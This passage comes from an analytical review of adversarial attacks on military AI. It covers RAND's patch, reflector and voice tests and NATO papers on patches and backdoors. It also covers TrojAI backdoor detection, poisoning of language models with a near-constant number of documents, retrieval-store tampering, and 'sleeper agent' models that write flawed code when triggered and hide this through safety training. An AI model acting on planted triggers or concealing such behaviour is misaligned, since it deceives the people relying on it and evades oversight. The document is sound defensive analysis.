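Zhang and colleagues argue that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time on a moving vehicle wouldn't be good enough, because Blue's AI would still correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, and a clever program could build an accurate track from those detections. The 3.3-second figure is simple arithmetic, although they present it as a prediction of their experiment. Video runs at 30 frames a second, so a patch that fails on 1 percent of frames allows 0.3 detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds.

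A note states the assumption that does the work, which is that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. They can't be, at least not fully. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre between frames, and the angle, the light and the distance barely change. If the patch fools the detector in one frame, it will very probably fool it in the next. Let $k$ be the number of effectively independent looks per second and $s$ the chance that the patch works on each look. Then

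$$\text{average wait for a detection} = \frac{1}{k(1-s)}\ \text{seconds}$$

With $s = 0.99$, the answer depends heavily on $k$:

| Effectively independent looks | Average wait | Chance of staying unseen for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a second (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | about 1 in 72 million |
| 1 a second | 100 seconds | 55% |
| 1 every ten seconds | 1,000 seconds | 94% |
| 1 for the whole pass | formula fails | 99% |

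In the last row, all the frames succeed or fail together, so the drone either sees the truck throughout its pass or never sees it, and there is no interval to calculate. No one has measured where a real patch would fall in this table, but RAND's own flights suggest it would not fall in the top row, because the interference depended strongly on altitude, which changes slowly.

A system that acted on every isolated detection would also act on every isolated false alarm, so engineers often require several detections close together. If Blue examined the video in blocks of five frames and required at least three detections in a block, an attack with RAND's 1 percent failure rate and independent failures would trigger an alert about once every five hours. Correlated failures would help Blue here because they would come in runs.

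The argument is strongest for a drone that circles for hours, because each pass brings a new angle and different light. Given how the real patterns performed, it is very generous to assume that one would work 99 percent of the time across all those conditions. The 3.3-second figure is not reassuring for a drone that makes a single quick pass.

### Reflectors on radar images

The scenario uses synthetic aperture radar, which sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a detailed image. It works at night and through vegetation. The images are hard to read without special training, which makes it tempting to use AI to interpret them.

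Paint won't fool a radar-based detector, so an attacker has to change the radar echo. Zhang and colleagues tested the cheapest way to do that, a corner reflector, which is a three-sided metal shape that bounces radar straight back and shows up as a bright spot. A reflector about a foot wide can appear brighter than anything near it. The team trained a detector on public radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle stitched into larger scenes, then simulated a reflector on top of each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images that included reflectors, its average precision rose to 56.

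The recovery is impressive, but Blue retrained against the same arrangement that Red had used, a one-foot reflector in the middle of the vehicle. The team expected that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely but didn't test them. They still considered reflectors a poor choice, because Blue would recognize a bright spot in the desert as a sign of something man-made and could take a closer look with a camera.

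A reflector is also an odd example of adversarial machine learning, because using one requires no knowledge of neural networks. The team tried to calculate the best positions for three reflectors, which would have been closer to a designed attack, but the published method kept settling on mediocre positions. They instead tried every position on a few images and found that the reflectors did the most harm when clustered around one vehicle.

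In the radar chapter, Zhang and colleagues argue that an enemy could use transmitters to put false information into the radar picture, which might fool people as well as AI. An enemy with that ability would have no reason to limit itself to subtle noise that fools only a model. They therefore conclude that, digital attacks aside, AI doesn't appear to add a weakness that an enemy would exploit beyond those radar already has. I think this is the right comparison, but it only addresses what AI adds, and radar can still be deceived.

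### Recordings of voices

In the last set of tests, Blue intercepts Red's voice messages and uses a program to identify the speaker. Red wants to defeat the program while keeping the message understandable to its own people. The scenario excludes encryption, which makes sense for a test of speech AI, although an enemy with something to hide would normally use it.

Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin to compare a well-known adversarial attack with three crude tricks. The attack, by Carlini and Wagner, adds noise too faint for a person to notice. The tricks were adding ordinary static, turning down the volume, and lowering the sampling rate, so the recording stores fewer measurements of the sound each second.

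| What Red does to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Lowers the volume | 75% |
| Uses the Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Adds static | 56% |
| Lowers the sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10 percent did serious damage, and listeners couldn't hear the difference. This is the report's best evidence for its claim that simple methods work better than sophisticated ones.

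The comparison is unfair, however, because Carlini and Wagner built their attack to make a program transcribe the wrong words. The 70 percent figure comes from RAND's test of whether the attack also happened to confuse a different program that identifies speakers, which RAND used partly because ready-made transcription models were scarce. The attack worked very well at its intended task. RAND's team made a program transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", and confirmed that the attack can succeed every time with about a minute of computing per second of audio.

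By then, an attack called FAKEBOB could target speaker identification using only queries. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, but they report its published success rates of 34 to 68 percent against models it wasn't designed on and 70 to 100 percent when played through the air. The over-the-air trials took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. The team's own attempt to send clips over a radio was inconclusive because even the undoctored clips arrived with too much static for the AI to transcribe.

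Blue could learn to spot the crude tricks, because static, low volume and low sampling rates each stood apart from normal speech in a statistical plot of the recordings. The Carlini-Wagner clips were much harder to distinguish from normal speech. Blue could also neutralise the sampling trick by converting every recording to the lowest rate before analysis.

Zhang and colleagues are more concerned about attacks on speech systems than their report's headline suggests. They write that these attacks "could be approaching operational relevance" and that AI could introduce additional risk in this area, but the key findings don't include these points.

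### Cheaper ways to hide

The whole report rests on the standard, which I find persuasive, that an adversarial attack deserves special worry only if it does something an enemy couldn't do more easily by other means. Hartnett and colleagues mention that a sticker might defeat a stop-sign detector, but that covering the sign with a bag would also work.

The team applied this standard unevenly. For voices, it compared methods directly, though with the problem just described. For radar, it argued from how the sensor works. For cameras, it made no comparison, and Hartnett and colleagues say future work should test ordinary camouflage against the same detectors. They add that the question matters less when the patches fail anyway, which is reasonable, but "cheaper and more effective" remains untested for cameras, which got the most attention.

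Van Etten trained a second detector to look for the patches, and it scored 68, compared with 55 for the original detector looking for unpatched vehicles. The patches were on average 24 percent easier to find than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. This is a serious drawback for camouflage, and a plain net might well work better.

Russian forces in Ukraine have since tried a cheap alternative in the field. By mid-2026 they were painting supply trucks in bold black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to pick out targets. The method requires neither gradients nor a copy of the detector. Experts interviewed for RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* expected some effect, because a detector trained on green trucks has had no examples of striped ones to learn from. There are no published measurements of whether the stripes work. Defence Express, a Ukrainian outlet quoted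 in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, doubted that they would matter much while people still approve the strikes, and noted that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the paint.

If the stripes do work, they would support RAND's view that enemies will prefer simple methods. But a defender whose model fails on a striped truck has still lost the target, whether or not anyone used optimisation to cause the failure. The same goes for the speaker-identification program that dropped to 32 percent. Simpler alternatives reduce the extra risk from adversarial attacks without making the AI safer to rely on.

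### Combining sensors, and the Uber crash

A printed patch can't fool radar, and neither a patch nor a reflector can disguise a voice. Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion to defeat most attacks because Red would have to deceive three very different sensors at once. They didn't build or test such a system, though they did examine one that had failed.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. According to the accident investigators, its software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it treated her as a new object and erased the record of where she had been, so it never had enough history to predict that she was crossing the car's path.

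Uber's software apparently trusted whichever sensor reported something, rather than taking a vote among them. RAND's warning about voting is based on the fact that two of the three kinds of sensor failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Something that confuses one sensor may well confuse another, in which case extra sensors provide less protection than their number suggests.

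Voting can go wrong even when the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has an 80 percent chance of detecting Red's asset, and the system requires at least two detections. It will catch the asset about 90 percent of the time. If Red blinds the camera, both remaining sensors must detect the asset, and the chance of catching it drops to 64 percent. A rule that accepts any single detection would still catch it 96 percent of the time, but it would also pass on every sensor's false alarms, and Blue doesn't have the people to check them.

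Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a list of objects and uses each object's history to match new detections to it, whatever label the latest sensor gives them. Uber made a similar change, and the investigators reported that it would have prevented the crash. Such a system should help against an attack that makes labels flicker, but not against one that suppresses detections from the start, because the object would never be added to the list.

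### Retraining after an attack

Zhang and colleagues compare AI to radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and whichever side responded faster had the advantage. Once the defender knows about an attack, they write, it is often trivial to train the model against that particular example. They estimate that developing a fix would take days to weeks and sending it out as software would take hours.

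It is hard for Blue to discover that an attack has happened. RAND did not quantify this step because it depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks. An attack that hides a truck produces no alert, and the footage looks as if nothing was there. The claim that Red can use an attack only once therefore holds only if Blue notices the attack. RAND proposes a support team that watches for odd patterns of failure.

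Retraining also covers only what Blue has seen. Van Etten trained his patch detector on ten patches, and it detected most of the others well. But it scored just 12 and 13 on two black-and-white patches, probably because they looked unlike its training examples. One of those two patches was the best of all 24 at hiding vehicles. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that Ukraine would need thousands of pictures of the striped trucks to retrain its models, and that Russia could then change the paint. A truck with swirls instead of stripes had already appeared.

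Paint is much cheaper than thousands of labelled pictures, so it isn't obvious to me that speed favours the defender here. It probably does if Red needs weeks to design a new pattern and Blue needs only days to learn it. A later RAND study, which Hartnett co-authored, took up the underlying problem in another field. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found that models that detect network intrusions and malware perform worse when the data they meet drift away from their training data. They recommend measuring how fast a model's data go stale, to estimate how long the model can be used before it needs complete retraining. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for the detectors in drones.

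### How far the verdict reaches

RAND tested ways of hiding from a model that was already trained. It did not test poisoning, so the results are no reason to think models are safe from backdoors. RAND's conclusion also doesn't cover attacks delivered digitally, although several of the tests used digital delivery as a convenient stand-in for an attacker's best case.

The omission of decoys matters because the patches RAND used are good at producing false detections, and Blue in the scenario has too few people to check them. Flooding Blue with false trucks might suit Red better than hiding a real one. Zhang and colleagues argue in a note that a flood of decoys would give Blue the examples it needs for retraining. That may be right, but they didn't test it. RAND had published a more pessimistic view in *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary for War on the Rocks. It described hypothetical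 "fog of war machines" that would plan deception automatically and leave an enemy's expensive sensors producing data that neither AI nor people could interpret.

Hartnett and colleagues spent only one to eight hours of computing on each detector, arguing that many real users will also take a public model and adjust it lightly. They didn't try the compact models that run on low-power hardware, the sort a small drone might carry, and they tested only one type of patch attack. Better models could change the result in either direction, since a stronger detector might resist patches or might give the attacker a more consistent target.

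The team also tried to reproduce other published attacks. Many worked, including the one on transcription, but some didn't. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the inventors of the attacks that failed had picked their best examples. If so, laboratory success rates may overstate how well such attacks work.

Detailed replies to these experiments are hard to find. Singh warns against complacency but does not address the tests themselves. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites RAND to support the view that academic attacks "may fail in real-world situations". RAND tested one type of patch in one desert, so its results cannot support a much stronger claim.

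RAND's later work has moved towards the question the 2022 team put off. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four contests that AI could change, and they advise the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. Adversaries of the United States could presumably do the same.

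## NATO research panels: doubts about patches, concern about tampered training data

RAND tested patches but not poisoning. In October 2021, researchers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) presented a paper on both at a NATO symposium. They judged that physical attacks such as patches were not yet likely to work "in the fog of war", but called backdoors a credible threat.

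NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) ran the symposium. Member countries do defence research together through the STO, mostly in panels of scientists from governments, universities and industry. Each scientist's own country pays for their time. The Information Systems Technology (IST) panel covers AI, and this symposium was its activity number 190, or IST-190. Its subject was AI in hybrid operations, which mix military force with means such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Papers given there represent their authors' views, not NATO's.

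### What angle and size do to a patch

The APL team found that a patch worked less often as the camera moved away from a head-on view, with success falling to zero at about 60 degrees to either side.

That limit is restrictive. A flat panel's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, so at 60 degrees it looks half as wide as it does head-on. The camera records half as many pixels across it, and the pattern is squashed. Suppose a truck carries a patch on one side and a camera at ground level may be anywhere around it. The camera is within 60 degrees of head-on in only a third of directions. If success also falls steadily from certain at head-on to zero at 60 degrees, the patch works about one time in six, averaged over all directions.

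A patch on the roof works better against a drone, but the same limit applies. For the patch to work, the drone has to be within 60 degrees of directly overhead, so its horizontal distance from the truck can't exceed about 1.7 times its height. At 400 feet, the height of most of RAND's flights, that is roughly 690 feet. A drone with a forward-looking camera may have spotted the truck well before it gets that close. The 60-degree figure comes from the patches and models that APL tested, and an attacker who designed a patch for slanted views might extend it. The attacker would still have to guess which views to design for, because the drone's operator chooses the route.

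Size was the other constraint, because larger patches worked better but were easier to see. In RAND's scenario, nobody watches footage that the AI hasn't flagged, so a conspicuous patch might go unnoticed for a long time. Visibility would matter more if the defender also ran a program to detect patches, as Van Etten did.

The APL researchers were also working on a way around this trade-off. Drenkow and colleagues report a method for designing semitransparent patches, which they describe as the first of their kind, to overcome the limits of scale while keeping the patch practical to deploy. If $b$ is the colour of the truck at some point, $q$ the colour of the pattern there and $\alpha$ the pattern's opacity, the camera sees roughly

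$$\alpha q + (1-\alpha)\, b$$

A low $\alpha$ lets most of the truck's own colour through. Each point of the pattern then affects the detector less, but the attacker can cover a larger area without making the pattern so noticeable. This doesn't obviously help when the camera is at a steep angle or too far away to resolve the pattern.

RAND's patches failed mainly because they were too small in the picture, and APL found that patches also have to face the camera. These results fit together, since a patch seen at an angle looks even smaller. Their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, though both teams tested their own designs, not ones an enemy had years to refine.

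The judgment "not yet" also applies only to 2021. Van Etten's digital patches and Russia's striped trucks came later, but neither shows whether a designed pattern now works in the field.

### A backdoor in a few hours

For the other half of the paper, the APL team planted a backdoor. This took a few hours and required no knowledge of the model except its training data.

Johns Hopkins APL had described what appears to be the same experiment in a press release in August 2020. The year before, one of its researchers had trained a backdoor into the laboratory's copy of a popular network, which then misclassified people who wore the trigger. Mike Wolmetz, who managed the laboratory's research on human and machine intelligence, called the problem "very asymmetric" because such weaknesses are easy to insert and often impossible to detect. Engineers have long had tools for finding malicious code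 in ordinary software, but a backdoor in a neural network consists of small differences spread over a very large number of weights, with no suspicious line of code to find.

The way the two attacks work explains much of the difference between the team's verdicts. Someone designing a patch can't change the model's weights, so they have to search for a pattern that leads the model to a wrong answer, and that pattern can stop working when the view changes. Someone planting a backdoor does change the weights, so they can use almost any mark. If the tampered training photographs show the orange square from the earlier drone example at many sizes and angles, the detector can learn to recognise it much as it learns to recognise a truck. The square must still be visible to the camera, but a plain shape in one colour is easier to make out from a distance than a detailed pattern.

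| | Patch | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the enemy must know | The model, or enough to build a good substitute | The training data |
| What the enemy must control | A surface that faces the camera | Some of the training data or the finished model, and later a trigger in the scene |
| When the model's weights change | Never | Before the army fields the model |
| How the defender might notice | The pattern is visible, and may cause odd detections | A test happens to include the trigger |

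The comparison is less fair in the second row. The few hours cover only building the backdoor. The researcher worked on the laboratory's own copy of the network, so nobody had to slip tampered photographs past a contractor or persuade an army to install the altered model. Knowing what is in a training set is also much easier than being able to change it. The team judged patches by whether they would work in the field, which is the hard part of that attack, but its backdoor experiment did not test the hard part of poisoning.

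Suppose a backdoor has a 90 percent chance of passing the army's tests and a 90 percent chance of working when the trigger appears. Let $a$ be the chance that the enemy gets it into the army's model in the first place. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times a = 0.81a$$

If a patch has a 5 percent chance of hiding a truck, the backdoor is more likely to succeed only when $a$ is above about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but the ranking depends on $a$, which can't be determined from the APL experiment. The value of $a$ would be very different for a public model that anyone can download than for a dataset that never leaves an air force's own network.

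A backdoor may be worth attempting even if it is less likely to work than a patch, because every copy of the model would carry it. One success could hide trucks from a whole fleet of drones until somebody discovered it, whereas an enemy using patches has to get the pattern, size and angle right for each truck. "Credible threat" is a fair description of backdoors, as long as readers don't take it as a finding that enemies can already get into military training data.

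### A missile the detector never reports

In *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, another IST-190 paper, de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern from the buyer's side. They worry that a commercial product may have been trained in ways that the customer can't verify by examining it. Their example is a missile detector that its maker has trained to report nothing when it sees one particular type of missile. The model is too large and complex for anyone to discover the manipulation. They also complain that many projects study how to manipulate learning systems and too few study how to build systems that resist manipulation.

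The paper poses this as a question and sets out what a NATO research group would investigate: how someone could carry out such training, how to train models safely, and what documentation a customer should demand. It won the symposium's best paper award, which suggests that the specialists there took the question seriously, but the award isn't evidence that anyone has sold such a detector.

The example is more troubling than an orange square in one respect, because the trigger is the missile itself. The enemy only has to fire it as planned, without painting or placing anything.

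The same feature should make the flaw easier to find, as long as the buyer has recordings of that type of missile. If that type makes up 2 percent of the buyer's test recordings and the detector normally catches 95 percent of missiles, the flaw lowers its overall score only to about 93 percent. A buyer who looks only at that score would probably accept the product. But a test with 200 recordings would contain about four of that type, and the detector would miss all four. An untampered detector would do that by chance about six times in a million, so a buyer who breaks the results down by missile type would have good reason to be suspicious.

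This check fails in two cases. The buyer may have no recordings of the missile, which is quite likely for a new or secret type. Or the maker may have chosen a trigger that no ordinary test would include, such as a marking on the missile's body, in which case a larger test set doesn't help. De Marchi and colleagues' interest in documentation makes more sense in these cases, because a record of where the training data came from can be useful without anyone guessing the trigger, as long as the supplier tells the truth.

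### Fake sensor data and records of decisions

De Marchi and colleagues don't think safe training is enough. They point out that armies feed sensor data straight into systems for fast analysis, and they want the input to be unpredictable enough that an enemy can't compromise the analysis with fake data. Their summary gives no method, but the APL result on viewing angles suggests one. An enemy who knows that a drone always passes overhead at noon can design a patch for that view. If the drone varies its height, route and timing, the patch has to work under conditions its designer couldn't foresee. Varying the flights takes little effort compared with building a new model, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor whose trigger the model recognises from any direction.

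Their third concern is accountability. They want a military system to record why it recommended an action, so that someone can later check whether the decision was right given the information available at the time. They say present models instead give "take it or leave it" output, and they expect the records to become harder for people to follow as systems grow more complex.

Such records could help with the delay before a defender notices an attack, which RAND couldn't quantify. But a log of recommendations would omit any truck or missile that the model never reported. To investigate a miss, the army would also have to keep the original sensor data, and Danks had warned that some systems may discard it after processing it on the sensor.

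### Cyber defence and the Chief Scientist's report

The APL team's doubts about patches don't apply to every military use of machine learning. IST-163, another group under the same panel, reported in 2022 on machine learning for cyber defence. In that field the attacker writes the files or sends the network traffic that a model examines, so viewing angle and dust don't interfere with the attack. If the defender uses a commercial product, the attacker may be able to buy a copy and practise against it, which a truck's crew can't do with a military drone. Cyber defenders also have to retrain their models often as threats change, and each round gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the data. These systems are therefore more exposed than the vehicle detector to both evasion and poisoning.

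The alliance's senior scientific adviser has also published a report on AI that sums up about a decade of STO research. In it, NATO presents AI largely as a way to help commanders notice threats. The report says that combining several sources gives better awareness and warning than relying on one, which fits RAND's hopes for sensor fusion. It also says that AI tools can pick out abnormal data and help to authenticate suspicious events automatically. But a tool that looks for abnormal data is often a learning system itself, and an enemy who poisoned its training data could teach it to treat abnormal data as normal.

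The report also cites STO researchers who blame AI's inability to infer context on a lack of annotated data for military applications. This bears on the APL backdoor because a country short of labelled military data has good reason to start from a public model, buy from a commercial supplier or share with its allies. Each of these can help it build a better detector, but also gives more people a chance to alter what the detector learns.

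## How analysts judge attacks through training data, supplied models and networks

For a backdoor to matter in war, four things have to go right for the enemy. In the case of the drone detector that ignores trucks marked with an orange square, they are:

1. Altered photographs get into the training set, or an altered model reaches the army.
2. The backdoor gets past the army's tests and survives any later retraining.
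3. Somebody paints orange squares on real trucks, and the drone's camera picks them up.
4. The drone misses a truck when the miss matters, and nothing else reports it.

Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, examined how an enemy might tamper with the data, models and code that developers share. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems* (2023) covers deliberate attacks on US Air Force systems, among other subjects. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent years looking for ways to find backdoors in finished models through its TrojAI programme. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor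 in a language model.

| | Getting in | Surviving tests and retraining | Trigger in the field | Useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn | Argued from attacks on ordinary software | Argued from laboratory results | Assumed | Assumed |
| National Academies | Examined, mostly as a cyber problem | Examined, without new experiments | Assumed | Flagged as poorly understood |
| Reese and colleagues | Surveyed, with a search of public models | Tested at length | Assumed | Assumed |
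| Souly and colleagues | Amount measured, access assumed | Not the main question | Assumed | Assumed |

The two columns on the right contain almost no evidence. For some attacks, that hardly matters. In one demonstration that Lohn describes, the trigger was a particular pair of glasses, which a spy would only have to put on to get past a face-recognition camera. A truck battalion faces a harder task because its paint has to match a trigger that another agency planted, perhaps years earlier. Someone has to tell the battalion what to paint without the secret getting out.

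### Getting something into the supply

Developers seldom build machine learning systems from scratch. They take a public dataset such as ImageNet, with its 14 million hand-labelled pictures, adapt a model that somebody else trained, and rely on code libraries with thousands of contributors. Lohn argues that Russian and Chinese hackers already attack ordinary software through its suppliers and will do the same to machine learning. Such attacks have many precedents. Intruders added a hidden password to the code of Juniper Networks, a firewall maker, and nobody noticed it for two years. Other attackers upload malicious code under a name similar to that of a popular package, so that people who mistype the name install it by mistake. An undergraduate who tried this in 2016 got his code into 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

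These cases show that attackers can get tampered material to military users without breaking into a military network. They are weaker evidence about backdoors in models, because a detector with a backdoor, unlike malicious code, can't report back to its author. Lohn's examples of poisoned data and models all come from researchers, and he admits that "it is difficult to know exactly how serious the security risks are".

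By January 2026, TrojAI's researchers had run their detection methods on models in public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Reese and colleagues add that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in real-world use, though they warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety. Their own results also show that the methods work poorly on very large models, so the search is more reassuring about small image models than about the language models that have since spread.

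Analysts describe openings that an enemy could use. Some large datasets are scattered over many web domains, and when a domain expires, anybody can buy it and change what the next developer downloads. Insiders could also tamper with a model. According to a Chinese report cited by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. But most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues list are thefts of trade secrets, which show that insiders had access but give little evidence of whether they would use it for sabotage.

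The evidence from the Air Force is thinner. The service asked the National Academies for a study, and the study committee gathered evidence through 2022 and early 2023 and visited Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Its report was peer reviewed and, unlike most of the papers in this debate, represents the position of the institution that published it. The report's three formal findings on adversarial attacks all concern gaps in research, and none is based on an attack on a fielded system. The Air Force had few AI systems to attack, as the committee found that it had been slow to adopt AI and had not yet acquired a modern AI capability through the standard process for its major programmes.

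One of those findings is that published attacks assume "unimpeded access" to the model and are unlikely to be practical against the protections on deployed Air Force systems. That may be right about an enemy who wants to study the drone's detector in service, but it doesn't apply to one who altered the training photographs before the detector existed. The committee qualifies the finding even for evasion, because an attack made without that access may still work.

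The committee also describes how an enemy can corrupt training data without hacking. The enemy can use camouflage, concealment or deception to shape what the sensors record, and some of those recordings will later become training data. Suppose the enemy leaves out plywood trucks that all carry the same marking, and the army's analysts correctly label them as decoys. A detector retrained on those pictures may learn that the marking means "not a truck". Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are all correct. How many such pictures this would take under field conditions is an open question, and the committee gives no estimate.

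### What tests can find

The National Academies' committee considers it "intractable" to test a model against every possible trigger. Even a ten-by-ten square of black or white pixels can hold $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$. Real triggers can also be coloured, larger, or anywhere in the picture.

The committee instead proposes a monitor that tracks the model's performance in use and reacts if it drops. Testers would plant a backdoor, trigger it, and check whether the monitor detected it. This test is sensible, but the committee proposes the monitor for attacks meant to degrade overall performance. A backdoor that hides six trucks out of thousands wouldn't set it off. For that kind of attack, the committee's remaining recommendation is to make tampering difficult.

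IARPA's TrojAI programme started from the less pessimistic premise that engineers might be able to identify a model with a backdoor before they deploy it, according to the short programme summary *TrojAI* (2024). The programme worked on finished models because a buyer often has nothing else to inspect. IARPA announced it in 2019, and work began in 2020. In each round, research teams received a mixture of clean and tampered models and had to identify the tampered ones. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. The first models classified images, and later ones analysed text, detected objects, played simple games and screened network traffic.

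The teams used two methods to avoid trying triggers one by one. The first was to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, preferably by comparing them with those of models known to be clean. This method is fast and worked best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor in large ones are too faint to stand out.

The other approach, trigger inversion, was arguably the more successful. It turns the attacker's own calculation into a test. Take a set of clean photographs and a wrong answer $t$, and search for one change $\delta$ that makes the model give that answer on all of them:

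$$\min_{\delta}\ \big[\text{average of } L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t)\big] + \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert$$

The last term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Almost any model will give a wrong answer if the pattern covers most of the picture. If a small pattern is enough to produce one particular answer, while every other answer needs a much larger one, somebody may have planted the small pattern. The search follows the gradient, so it doesn't have to try all $2^{100}$ possibilities, but it can miss kinds of trigger it wasn't set up to find.

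It can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop these "natural Trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. They make it harder for a tester to tell sabotage from sloppy training. An enemy may find them more useful than a planted backdoor because they require no access to the training data, so the first two conditions on the list no longer apply.

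False alarms would matter much more to a buyer than to a competitor on a leaderboard. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detection program catches 90 percent of tampered models but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. Out of a thousand models, the program would flag about 50 clean ones and, most likely, the tampered one, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. These rates are invented, but sabotage is presumably rare, and if so, most of any screening program's alarms will be false unless its false-alarm rate is tiny.

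It is unclear what a buyer should do with a flagged model. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA that shrinking a model was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". Engineers do this by training a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. If they use clean examples, the smaller model never sees the trigger and is less likely to learn its effect. Reese hoped the research might eventually lead to a commercial antivirus program for AI. TrojAI's final report, however, describes complete removal as an unsolved problem, since nobody can be certain that the repaired model is clean.

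Engineers routinely compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, so that it will run on a small device such as a drone. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, cites experiments in which a model behaved well until this compression triggered misbehaviour. An air force that tests only the full model on its servers could miss the problem in the compressed version it flies.

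Retraining isn't a dependable cure either. Lohn describes language models that users could retrain on new data without stopping them from responding to unusual letter combinations such as "cf". This sort of evidence is fairly strong, because researchers can check directly whether a backdoor is still there. TrojAI provides the strongest available evidence on detection. Its view of backdoors isn't fully independent of the earlier NATO work, though, because Nathan Drenkow and Neil Fendley, who presented the Johns Hopkins paper, also belonged to TrojAI's test team.

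### Language models in a headquarters

A headquarters might use a language model to summarise the day's reports or search old ones. Such models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it public. Until recently, the amount seemed to offer some protection, because researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of it. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text had effects that lasted through later safety training. At that rate, an attacker would need 6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training set of 6 billion, and 260 million in a set of 260 billion.

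Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies, tested that assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, using larger training sets for larger models, and added poisoned documents. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the share of poisoned text needed fell by a factor of roughly 43 from the smallest training set to the largest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to an organisation's own work.

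A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents. Training on more clean text improves how the model handles ordinary sentences but doesn't teach it to ignore the trigger. If so, adding clean data reduces the poisoned share of the training data without weakening the attack.

The finding removes one obstacle within the first condition but leaves the others in place. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past any filtering by the developer and couldn't be sure they had survived it. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. A backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense would be a nuisance in a headquarters, but making the model leave a particular enemy unit out of a summary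 would require much more specific control over its output.

The fine-tuning result may matter more to military users than the headline result. A defence ministry can't inspect everything an American or Chinese company trained a model on, but it can inspect the few thousand documents it uses to adapt that model. It should inspect them because some will quote text the enemy wrote, such as intercepted messages, broadcasts or captured papers.

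The main difference between text and trucks is how easily an enemy can deliver the trigger. A painted trigger has to be visible from the air, at the right angle, on the right day. A phrase only has to be in a document that the model reads, and an enemy can put it in a press release. Reese and colleagues describe experiments with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws into computer code when it indicated 2024. Nobody has to deliver a trigger that is just a date. The third condition, which looks like the hardest for an enemy hiding vehicles, is therefore close to trivial for text. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training against known bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better and so hide the behaviour.

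Reese and colleagues conclude that language models "represent a security crisis". The possible inputs are too numerous, and the triggers can be too abstract, for the detection methods that worked on pictures. They were reporting for the intelligence community's research programme, three months after the October study, and were more pessimistic about language models than about anything else they examined. They were judging how poor the defences are, and had found no hidden triggers in use, so their conclusion doesn't imply that enemies have planted any.

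Tampering with the documents that a headquarters' AI system consults may be easier than tampering with its training data. Many systems retrieve material from a document store before the model answers. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that slip misleading records into such a store, where they can affect the answer to every later question on the same subject. Because the store takes in new documents all the time, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the next model. Strictly speaking, this isn't poisoning, because the model's weights never change, and a search for backdoors in the model would find nothing.

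Whether a bad summary changes a decision depends on who else has read the reports. An officer who knows the front line may notice at once that a unit is missing, but this becomes less likely the more the staff relies on the summary because there are too many reports to read. The National Academies' third finding is that the effect of adversarial attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood".

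### If the enemy is already inside the network

Many of these attacks need the kind of network access that led RAND to set digital delivery aside. The objection is that an intruder with that access could do more harm by stealing war plans or shutting the system down. The National Academies' committee thinks ordinary intrusions "may be an even larger risk" than attacks specific to AI.

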